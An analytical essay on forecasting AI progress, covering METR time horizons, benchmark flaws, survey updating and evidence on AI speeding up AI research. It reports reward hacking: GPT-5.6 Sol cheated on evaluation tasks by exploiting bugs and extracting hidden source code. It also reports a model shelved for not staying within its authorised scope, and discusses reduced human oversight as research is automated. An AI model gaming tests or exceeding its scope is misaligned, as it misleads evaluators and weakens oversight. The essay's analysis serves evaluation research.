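If panelists meant their conditional answers, a surprise should move their long-run forecasts by about as much as those answers implied. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a long-run question for the first time. Panelists forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8, agriculture is at 9 and the rise of humans is at 10.

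Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far, as we'd expect if they had been more surprised. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 11% of participants lowered their answer by more than a full level, while 15% raised it by that much. Nearly all the benchmark surprises were upward, so many of these changes must have had other causes. People also give somewhat different answers to the same hard question on different days, and we can't separate that noise from learning without knowing how much their answers vary.

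In 2025 the experts gave level 9 or above a 32% chance on average, and in 2026 they gave it 35%, although not all the same people answered. That change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.14, as though they had judged nine months of news to be only 14% more probable in a high-impact future than otherwise. The experts could be stubborn, but a small change could also be correct. A person who expects capabilities to grow quickly and their effects to arrive slowly shouldn't change her forecast for 2040 much because of a mathematics test. The survey also closed before FrontierMath reached 94%.

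No study has yet collected all the data needed to tell which explanation is right. To check whether someone followed through, we need her original forecast, her conditional forecasts, the result, and her new forecast. None of the 18 questions in LEAP's first three surveys asks how a benchmark result would change a long-run view, and LEAP's AGI question has no earlier round to compare with. The collaboration and the interview study did collect conditional answers, but about extinction, and most of the events that would test them won't be settled until 2030. One of the next steps McCaslin and colleagues list is to check whether people then update as they expected to.

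In a later LEAP survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists answered conditional questions in the other direction. They considered what rapid progress would bring, such as a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Such answers give the probability of an outcome if progress is rapid, which is one of the two probabilities needed for a likelihood ratio. A rise in life expectancy would come far too late to be a useful sign, but the panel could answer the same question about agents or research productivity next year, once assuming rapid progress and once assuming slow progress.

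LEAP could also test whether panelists update as they said they would. It could ask each panelist now for two AGI dates, one if the 80% horizon reaches eight hours by the end of 2027 and one if it doesn't, and then ask for the date again in January 2028. Someone who started at 2050, said she would move to 2042 if the horizon reached eight hours, and answered 2048 after it did would have moved a quarter as far as she had said. One such case would prove little, since other news could also affect her answer. But that news will reach everybody, so the researchers could compare people who had said they would move a long way with people who had said they would hardly move. If the two groups moved by the same amount, their conditional answers would have been a poor guide to how they update.

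## Capability tests as conditions

One possible update condition is an 80% time horizon of eight hours by the end of 2027. Its advantages are a specific number, a date and an independent organisation, METR, to measure it. But it works only if METR can still measure a horizon that long at the deadline, on the same scale as when the forecaster wrote the condition.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

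METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The version it adopted in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest over 20 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so that one very slow person doesn't affect the result too much. When it has no reliable human time, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

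An AI then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and passes or fails each time. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write in terms of odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which gives:

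80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which implies a very flat success curve, with a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model has a 66% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 30% chance of completing a 48-hour one, although METR has no tasks that long.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can work unattended. An AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. In a January 2026 note on the horizon's limitations, one of its main authors at METR (2026) wrote that many people misread it and overstate its precision.

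### When the test runs out of hard tasks

On 8 May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Conditions set above that level are therefore hard to check. Most of Cotra's January forecast for the end of the year fell in this range, since she had put about 80% of her probability above 15 hours. Even the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval that included her 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles.

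Long tasks are scarce, and METR (2026) said in its announcement of the new version that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A few tasks can therefore change the result substantially. When METR (2026) examined its own modelling in March, it found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of research tasks at which the model was unusually good. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks.

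Easy tasks can distort the result too. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. A long-horizon condition near the ceiling can therefore be met partly because a model failed some very short tasks.

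METR said in its February 2026 progress report that the enlarged set of tasks was already nearly saturated. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) instead ran five separate tests, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a budget. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. These improve the test, but a threshold written for the old tasks may mean something different on the new ones. A forecaster can allow for this by requiring METR, or someone else, to run several models on both versions of the test before a judge converts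 the old threshold.

### When the scoring rule changes the answer

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

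| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

A condition with a 24-hour threshold would fail under the standard rule and pass under either of the others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the strict figure puts Sol about level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview.

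The standard rule is the best default, because a customer who asked for honest work would not accept the cheating. But it may understate what a model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have solved it properly if it had found no shortcut. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids that problem in principle, but it left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so a fixed scoring rule doesn't make the result fully repeatable.

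METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and from the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but a forecaster who wants to know whether the trend has changed can't use an estimate that is partly based on the trend.

### When the method changes after the forecast

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalized steep curves. This made every curve slightly too flat, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered 80% horizons generally. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut reduces a 15-hour horizon to 12 hours, so a condition with a 14-hour threshold could have been met in February but not in March.

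The move to Time Horizon 1.1 in January had changed some figures much more. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. People had already drawn conclusions from the old figures. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed GPT-5's newly published horizons, including one of 25 minutes at 80% success. A reader called this strong evidence against AI 2027's fastest curve, which seemed to show four hours by the end of the year. The reasoning was sensible, but within six months METR had raised its 50% estimate for the model and the AI Futures Project had found an error in the published curve.

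More revisions may come, in either direction. METR's March analysis suggests that the longest tasks are probably shorter than listed, because timing errors tend to push some tasks to the top of the list. Correcting for that might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. However, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, and got horizons 28% to 47% higher. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, so growth is a safer basis for a condition than the horizon itself, as long as the forecaster fixes the period over which it is measured.

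### When the growth rate depends on the window

METR's January announcement gave three doubling times, depending on the year in which the trend line starts. Applied to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours, they give very different forecasts for a year later:

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
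| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

"Horizons double in under 120 days" was therefore true over one window and false over another on the day METR published these figures. The best window to use depends on whether the recent pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

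The scale may exaggerate part of the acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models went through this easier range between 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour. This probably explains some of the speed in the two shorter windows, but it can't explain the rise from one hour to five during 2025.

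### The same faults in benchmarks

Within 14 months, FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, became too easy for AI models to be useful as a condition. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the new set and Epoch had declared it saturated.

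The Forecasting Research Institute's rule is to test models on the original problems if a benchmark changes. This protects a forecast against new and easier problems, but here it would also keep the wrong answers, so a model could lose points for being right. It would be better to compare models on the original problems that turned out to be sound.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that AI 2027 used for one of its predictions, has flaws that can make scores too low or too high. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject some correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score 84%, just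 short of the 85% that AI 2027 predicted for mid-2025. But OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes scores too high. The newer and harder SWE-bench Pro could also reject correct solutions, since it too grades them by running tests written for one particular fix.

Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it remembers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory features OpenAI had designed. The standard harness is better for measuring how much models have improved, because earlier scores are comparable with it. But the 99.9% score is a better measure of whether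 AI can play these games at all, since anyone who needs that ability will use the software that brings it out. A condition of "90% on ARC-AGI-3" doesn't specify the harness, so people could argue afterwards about whether Astra met it.

METR saw a smaller version of this when it changed its testing software. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78, though some of the change was noise.

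### A high score without the ability

Even a test with none of these faults covers only tasks that someone can specify in full and mark automatically, and AI companies can train their models on very similar tasks. When METR graded AI's work as a whole instead of by automatic checks, performance dropped substantially. Newsroom America reports that for the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test next is a large part of research, so a long horizon on software tasks is weak evidence about whether an AI could run a research project.

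Companies' data on their own work come closer to what most forecasters care about. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Their success rate varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

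If we put the two October figures into METR's formula, placing the tasks at the middle of each range, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. Naam also gives 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. He says horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long.

Those ratios don't come entirely from messy work. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. Dividing the ratios by ten leaves only a threefold or fourfold gap. But someone who wrote "an eight-hour horizon" and meant "a day of my colleague's work" would be wrong by the full ratio. Slow progress doesn't explain the gap either, since OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months.

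### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

A condition can also remain unmet after AI has acquired the ability that people had in mind. Metaculus has asked since 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. Its resolution criteria require one system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, by seeming human to judges;
- score at least 90% on a hard test of what pronouns refer to;
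- beat 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms of it, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

These tests were sensible choices in 2020, when each seemed to need a different kind of intelligence. But the Loebner contest last ran in 2019, so somebody would have to organise a similar test. Companies now train models on so much internet text that it surely includes more than ten SATs. An AI that solves research problems in mathematics could therefore fail the SAT condition because of its training data. Companies also have little reason to spend time on a game from 1984.

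In July 2026 the forecasters' median date was still August 2028. They may expect AI to lack some required capability until then, or they may be guessing when somebody will run the tests and how strictly Metaculus will interpret the rules. A change in the date is poor evidence about AI unless we know which of these expectations changed. People who write conditions can reduce this problem by stating the purpose of each test and allowing the judge to replace a defunct one. This gives the judge more discretion, but that is worth accepting when the deadline is many years away.

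### Paused training and withheld models

A model may lack a score because the evaluator has not had time to test it, so a missing score does not show that the model fell short of a threshold. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on its page among the models without a horizon, and explains that its capacity is limited and that one evaluation typically takes at least a week or two.

Withheld models cause a larger distortion. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026 and had not released them when METR reported in November. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models also rule out an argument that Mowshowitz notes is possible with public models alone, that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

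Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had also paused training of its latest models. OpenAI released its next Astra model, GPT-6.2, on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Until then, the public had gone almost eleven weeks without a newer Astra model to test, though OpenAI had one for at least the last seven.

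Companies have the most reason to hold back models that seem dangerous, and those are often the most capable. Public test scores can therefore understate progress most when it is fastest.

How a pause should count depends on what the forecaster wants to know. If she is forecasting when AI will transform the economy, a pause is a real delay and the deadline should stay where it is. If she wants to know how hard the technical problem is, she should extend the deadline by the length of the pause. Withheld models should count if an outside organisation tests them before the deadline, even if it publishes the results later. But the companies decide which outsiders get access. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access much like that of employees, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such access is at the company's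 discretion.

### Rewriting "agents become useful in 2026"

Suppose a forecaster had wanted to turn this vague claim into an update condition at the end of January 2026, just after METR released Time Horizon 1.1. She wants to know how hard the technical problem is, so pauses extend her deadline. She could have written:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A public model has an 80% time horizon of at least four hours |
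| Test version | Time Horizon 1.1, read from METR's data file; corrections of errors count, new tasks don't |
| Cheating | Cheating attempts are failures; if discarding them would reverse the result, the judge uses the fallback |
| Judge | A named researcher who works for no AI company and whom a sceptic has accepted |
| Deadline | Model public by 31 December 2026, result published by 31 March 2027 |
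| Pauses | If a leading company stops training its best models for over 30 days, both dates move back by as long |
| Fallback | If METR has no reliable figure, the best public agent attempts 100 four-hour office tasks that professionals chose in advance, and must finish 80 without correction |
| Update | 60% likely in the fast scenario, 20% in the slow one |

With those likelihoods, a forecaster who gave the fast scenario 30% would raise that to 56% if the condition came true and lower it to 18% if it didn't.

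The fallback needs 100 tasks because a small test is too easy to pass by luck. An agent with a true success rate of 70% would have a 24% chance of finishing at least 16 tasks out of 20, but only about a 2% chance of finishing at least 80 out of 100. The 100 tasks would take professionals 400 hours to do themselves, so the larger test isn't the main measure.

The more detailed clauses would have mattered. Todd puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3.1 hours and Naam puts it at four, so the verdict could have depended on whether the judge used METR's data file or someone's reading of a chart. METR's November update then introduced different tasks, so a judge in December 2026 would probably have to use the fallback.

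The precise version leaves out much of what people mean by "useful". An agent that succeeds six times out of ten can be very useful if its mistakes are easy to spot, but the condition doesn't count it. The condition also doesn't cover what the agent costs or whether a hospital or a bank is allowed to use it. Unless the judge uses the fallback, a model could pass on software tasks alone while office workers found it no help. The forecaster could write a second condition about how many hours people in other jobs use agents, but that would measure diffusion as much as capability, and she would need to give it separate likelihoods.

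## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A forecaster who extends a trend line assumes the forces behind it will stay about as strong. AI that speeds up AI research would break this assumption, because each improvement would bring the next one sooner. Many forecasters therefore treat it as the most telling sign of the fast scenario. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the extreme case, which Tom Davidson studies at the research group Forethought. He thinks perhaps fewer than a hundred top researchers drive today's biggest innovations in AI. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation of AI could design the next.

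### From faster coding to faster progress

A large gain in coding speed can produce a much smaller gain in the pace of AI progress. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI makes that part ten times faster. Their work now takes 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the time it used to, so they get about 1.6 times as much done.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally and the company gets no extra chips, algorithms improve only about 1.25 times as fast (the square root of 1.6). If better algorithms account for half of AI progress, and larger training runs supply the other half at the old rate, overall progress is then 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5, or about 1.1 times as fast.

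| What AI makes ten times faster | Research labour | Better algorithms | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding only | 1.6 times | 1.25 times | 1.1 times |
| All research labour | 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |

These shares are invented, and the calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, which Greenblatt has pointed out they wouldn't. If two lines of research are equally good and AI makes one of them 30 times faster, Amdahl's law with a fixed mix allows a speed-up of only 1.9 times. But researchers would put all their time into the faster line, which could speed them up more than tenfold unless good ideas in that line soon ran out.

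### Whether engineering is the bottleneck

Greenblatt made that argument in January 2025, in the comments under Newman's list of nine signs. He had asked Newman to imagine AI that raised productivity at a company such as OpenAI by as much as making its researchers work ten times faster would. He put the chance of this by January 2027 at about 20%, and thought companies might well achieve it by scaling up the methods they already had.

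A commenter, Thane, thought that computing power and judgement limit AI research far more than engineering does, and cited a remark by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever that 95% of progress comes from running big experiments quickly. If engineering were the bottleneck, Thane argued, AI companies would already have hired many more engineers. The companies' chips are already busy, so faster engineers would mostly wait longer to use them. Somebody also has to choose which idea to try at full scale, and a clever trick may clash with a dozen others already built into the system. Thane thought AI short of AGI might double what researchers get done but wouldn't multiply it by ten.

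Greenblatt replied that he was claiming ten times the labour, which is compatible with a much smaller gain in progress. He thought most of that labour was engineering, and that good engineers also make experiments cheaper. He estimated that 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each working a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year, while 2,000 chips for one researcher's experiments would cost $35 million. The AI workers would therefore use little of the computing power.

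The hiring argument is Thane's weakest, because no company can hire a person who works ten times as fast, day and night, for almost nothing. The argument about chips has held up better. Nathan Helm-Burger, who also took the 2030 bet against Barnett and Besiroglu, guessed that experiments used only about 4% of companies' computing power, and suggested that companies could get about 16 times more for experiments by taking it all from training. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 experiments already took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development, and final training runs only 10%, so ending the final runs would add little.

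Newman had a more practical doubt. In 35 years of programming, he had never led a team more than about five times as productive as he was alone, because explaining tasks and checking results took so much of his time.

#### What each of them would accept

Greenblatt and Thane agreed on two cruxes: whether scaling current methods would produce AI that does most of the software engineering at AI companies with little help, and whether cheap, very fast engineering would greatly speed up research labour. The coding agents of 2026 have shifted the evidence on the first well towards Greenblatt's view, although OpenAI's agents still often needed a person's help with longer tasks. The second is still open.

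Thane first asked for AI that invents a new field of science, and Greenblatt objected that the world would be in upheaval long before that. Thane then proposed a better test with three parts:

- the difficulty of the research problems an AI can solve keeps rising, almost without limit, as it gets more time to think;
- longer thinking helps much more than running many attempts side by side;
- the amount of human supervision hardly grows.

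This test would distinguish an AI that corrects its own course from one that guesses often and checks its guesses, but it has no number or date. Thane also said that agents replacing a good share of experienced programmers in 2025 or 2026 would disprove the sceptical view.

Greenblatt named no result that would lower his estimate, but the deadline for the outcome he gave a 20% chance is next month. If the report is accurate, the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October would meet that forecast. If the true figure is well below ten, that would count only slightly against him, because he thought a miss was the more likely result.

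Newman said that a tenfold gain by January 2027 would make him think AGI was near, because he believed only something close to AGI could produce it. If AI far from AGI produced it, he would consider his picture of the world "very confused" and would probably expect AGI sooner. If Anthropic's staff are even roughly right, the situation at the end of 2026 looks a lot like the second case.

Helm-Burger came closest to stating a complete update condition. He wanted to test ideas from neuroscience, and said that if he got the engineers and chips to do so and the experiments failed, he would move his forecast for AGI from two or three years away to between five and ten.

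### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether AI makes people faster, since it doesn't depend on their own impressions. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 of their own tasks, mostly an hour or two long, and decided at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

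METR began a second trial that August, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result rules out a zero effect. METR warned that both figures are unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

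Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours without AI. AI saves 4% of the time on seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each. If she leaves those three out of the trial, the trial shows a saving of 4%, but the saving over all ten tasks is 25%.

This design works less well as AI improves, since the people and tasks that gain the most drop out first. An update condition that requires a large effect in such a trial might therefore not be met even in the fast scenario. METR is considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit, though fixed tasks may be less like their real work. Both trials also measured open-source development rather than AI research, where testing an idea can mean waiting for thousands of chips.

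### What staff report

Surveys give much larger numbers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers told METR in early 2026 that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff put their gain from Claude Mythos Preview at about 4x. By October, they put their gain from a stronger internal model at 12x.

METR has repeatedly found that people judge their own speed-up badly. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside review of Anthropic's February risk report, criticises the company's use of a staff survey for this reason. The rise from 4 to 12 would be better evidence than either figure if staff exaggerated by the same factor each time. But they may exaggerate more now, because the longer people use AI, the harder it is to imagine working without it.

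Counts of output avoid that problem but have others. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But people still had to review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review became the new bottleneck. Anthropic called this a case of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up.

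Another of Anthropic's measures concerns judgement, which Thane thought AI couldn't supply. The company compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's at points in real research work. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This supports Greenblatt's view, but picking the next step is easier than deciding which problem deserves a year of work. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 essay behind the comparison, that Claude has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

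In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers and had them carry out the whole projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they fit Thane's view that engineering is the easier part.

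### What the companies count

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involved) to level 5 (no human involved). At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", doing most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

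We can't convert these shares into a speed without knowing how much time AI saves at each level. Suppose the work that Claude leads goes ten times faster, another 64% of the work is at level 3, and the remaining 10% is unchanged. For the same index value, the overall speedup is 1.8 times if level 3 makes work 1.5 times faster, and 2.9 times if level 3 makes it three times faster. The ratings are also hard to check. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that they come from internal records such as Slack messages, and Anthropic has said that its own models did the rating.

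OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", on the schedule it had set a year earlier. The company defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so an agent that finished only one in five such tasks could qualify.

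The data OpenAI published with the claim are more useful. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 days for each day a human researcher worked, and the median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day at the company's public prices. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had many more chips than in 2025, so agents don't account for the whole increase.

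In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models as a security measure, and the computing power that researchers devoted to experiments with them fell by 59% in a week. Other experiments took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had plenty of experiments waiting for chips, as Thane would have predicted. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments.

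### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

AI can speed up research without setting off the runaway process that Davidson studies. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep getting faster even with a fixed number of researchers and chips. This needn't happen even after AI has automated all AI research, because new ideas also get harder to find. In their model it happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

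return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1. Epoch's Capabilities Index rises about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.72 (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale), and the calculation assumes that better algorithms have the same effect. The condition is then met if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

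To estimate the actual gain, they used the fourfold figure from Anthropic's survey and assumed that AI gave no help in February 2025, when Claude's score was 16 points lower. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point corresponded to a gain of about 9%, well short of 15%.

The conclusion is less certain than the gap suggests. One estimate they cite has algorithms improving tenfold a year. Using that figure in the formula instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the process would already be self-sustaining. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true gain were twofold, each point would be worth only about 4%.

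An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the staff's estimate really tripled between spring and October while Anthropic's best model gained seven index points, each point raised the estimate by 17%, or by 12% if the gain was ten points. Both figures overstate the growth in research effort because they ignore the experiments that staff can't speed up, but they show that the loop could cross the threshold without anyone outside noticing.

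A shortage of computing power could still prevent a runaway acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued in March 2025 that better software alone might be enough to cause one, but more recent evidence in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues counts against this. Algorithms for the first stage of training have improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale, so many new ideas may help only when companies also have more chips.

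The acceleration could also be narrow. AI helps most with work that a computer can check, such as making programs run faster on the chips. If those programs already run at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most make them twice as efficient. After that, progress depends on the parts of research that AI didn't speed up. Benchmark scores might also rise quickly while AI got no better at messy work, and anyone who followed only the scores would mistake this for the fast scenario.

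### Anthropic's threshold of a doubling

Anthropic's threshold, a sustained doubling of the pace of progress because of AI, is easier to state. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2026, concluded that the threshold had not been reached.

METR's November estimate comes close to Anthropic's threshold. If AI caused 80% of the rise to 1.9 times the earlier rate, AI's contribution is a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. The same calculation at the ends of METR's confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4, so Anthropic may already have passed the threshold.

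The doubling has to be sustained to count, because one unusually large model can look like an acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raised this possibility about Mythos in the spring. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but that it was too early to say whether progress had sped up. In September Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, argued that the level of AI's abilities had risen but the rate of improvement had not. METR's figures for Anthropic are evidence against Naam's view, since they compare rates and include models finished after Mythos. The figures for the industry as a whole support him more, because the speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models.

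Even an unchanged rate of progress wouldn't prove that AI contributes little. Leading companies have needed two to three times as many staff each year to keep algorithms improving at a steady pace. If they slowed their hiring and AI made up the difference, the pace would stay the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds, using a mathematical model, that AI progress can start to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, and can also be rapid without amplifying itself. A forecaster who watches only the pace could therefore overestimate or underestimate AI's contribution.

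We also can't infer researchers' productivity from the pace of progress without knowing how much labour matters relative to chips. If algorithms account for half of progress, and progress overall is 1.7 times as fast, then algorithms are improving about 2.4 times as fast. If labour and chips matter equally, giving labour an exponent of 0.5, that would take about six times the research labour. With an exponent of 0.3 it would take almost 20 times, and with 0.7 less than four. Until somebody settles the dispute between Greenblatt and Thane, the twelvefold survey figure could be about right or several times too high.

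### Getting evidence out of the companies

Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. But the companies hold the data, choose the measures and have a stake in the results. The bias may not always go the same way, because a high figure impresses investors, while a low one can keep a company under a threshold that would require costly precautions.

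The problem may get worse. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (*Into the mist*, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop on automated AI research expected people to oversee less of the research as AI did more of it. Faster progress would also make it harder for everyone, including the companies' own executives, to notice what was happening in time to intervene.

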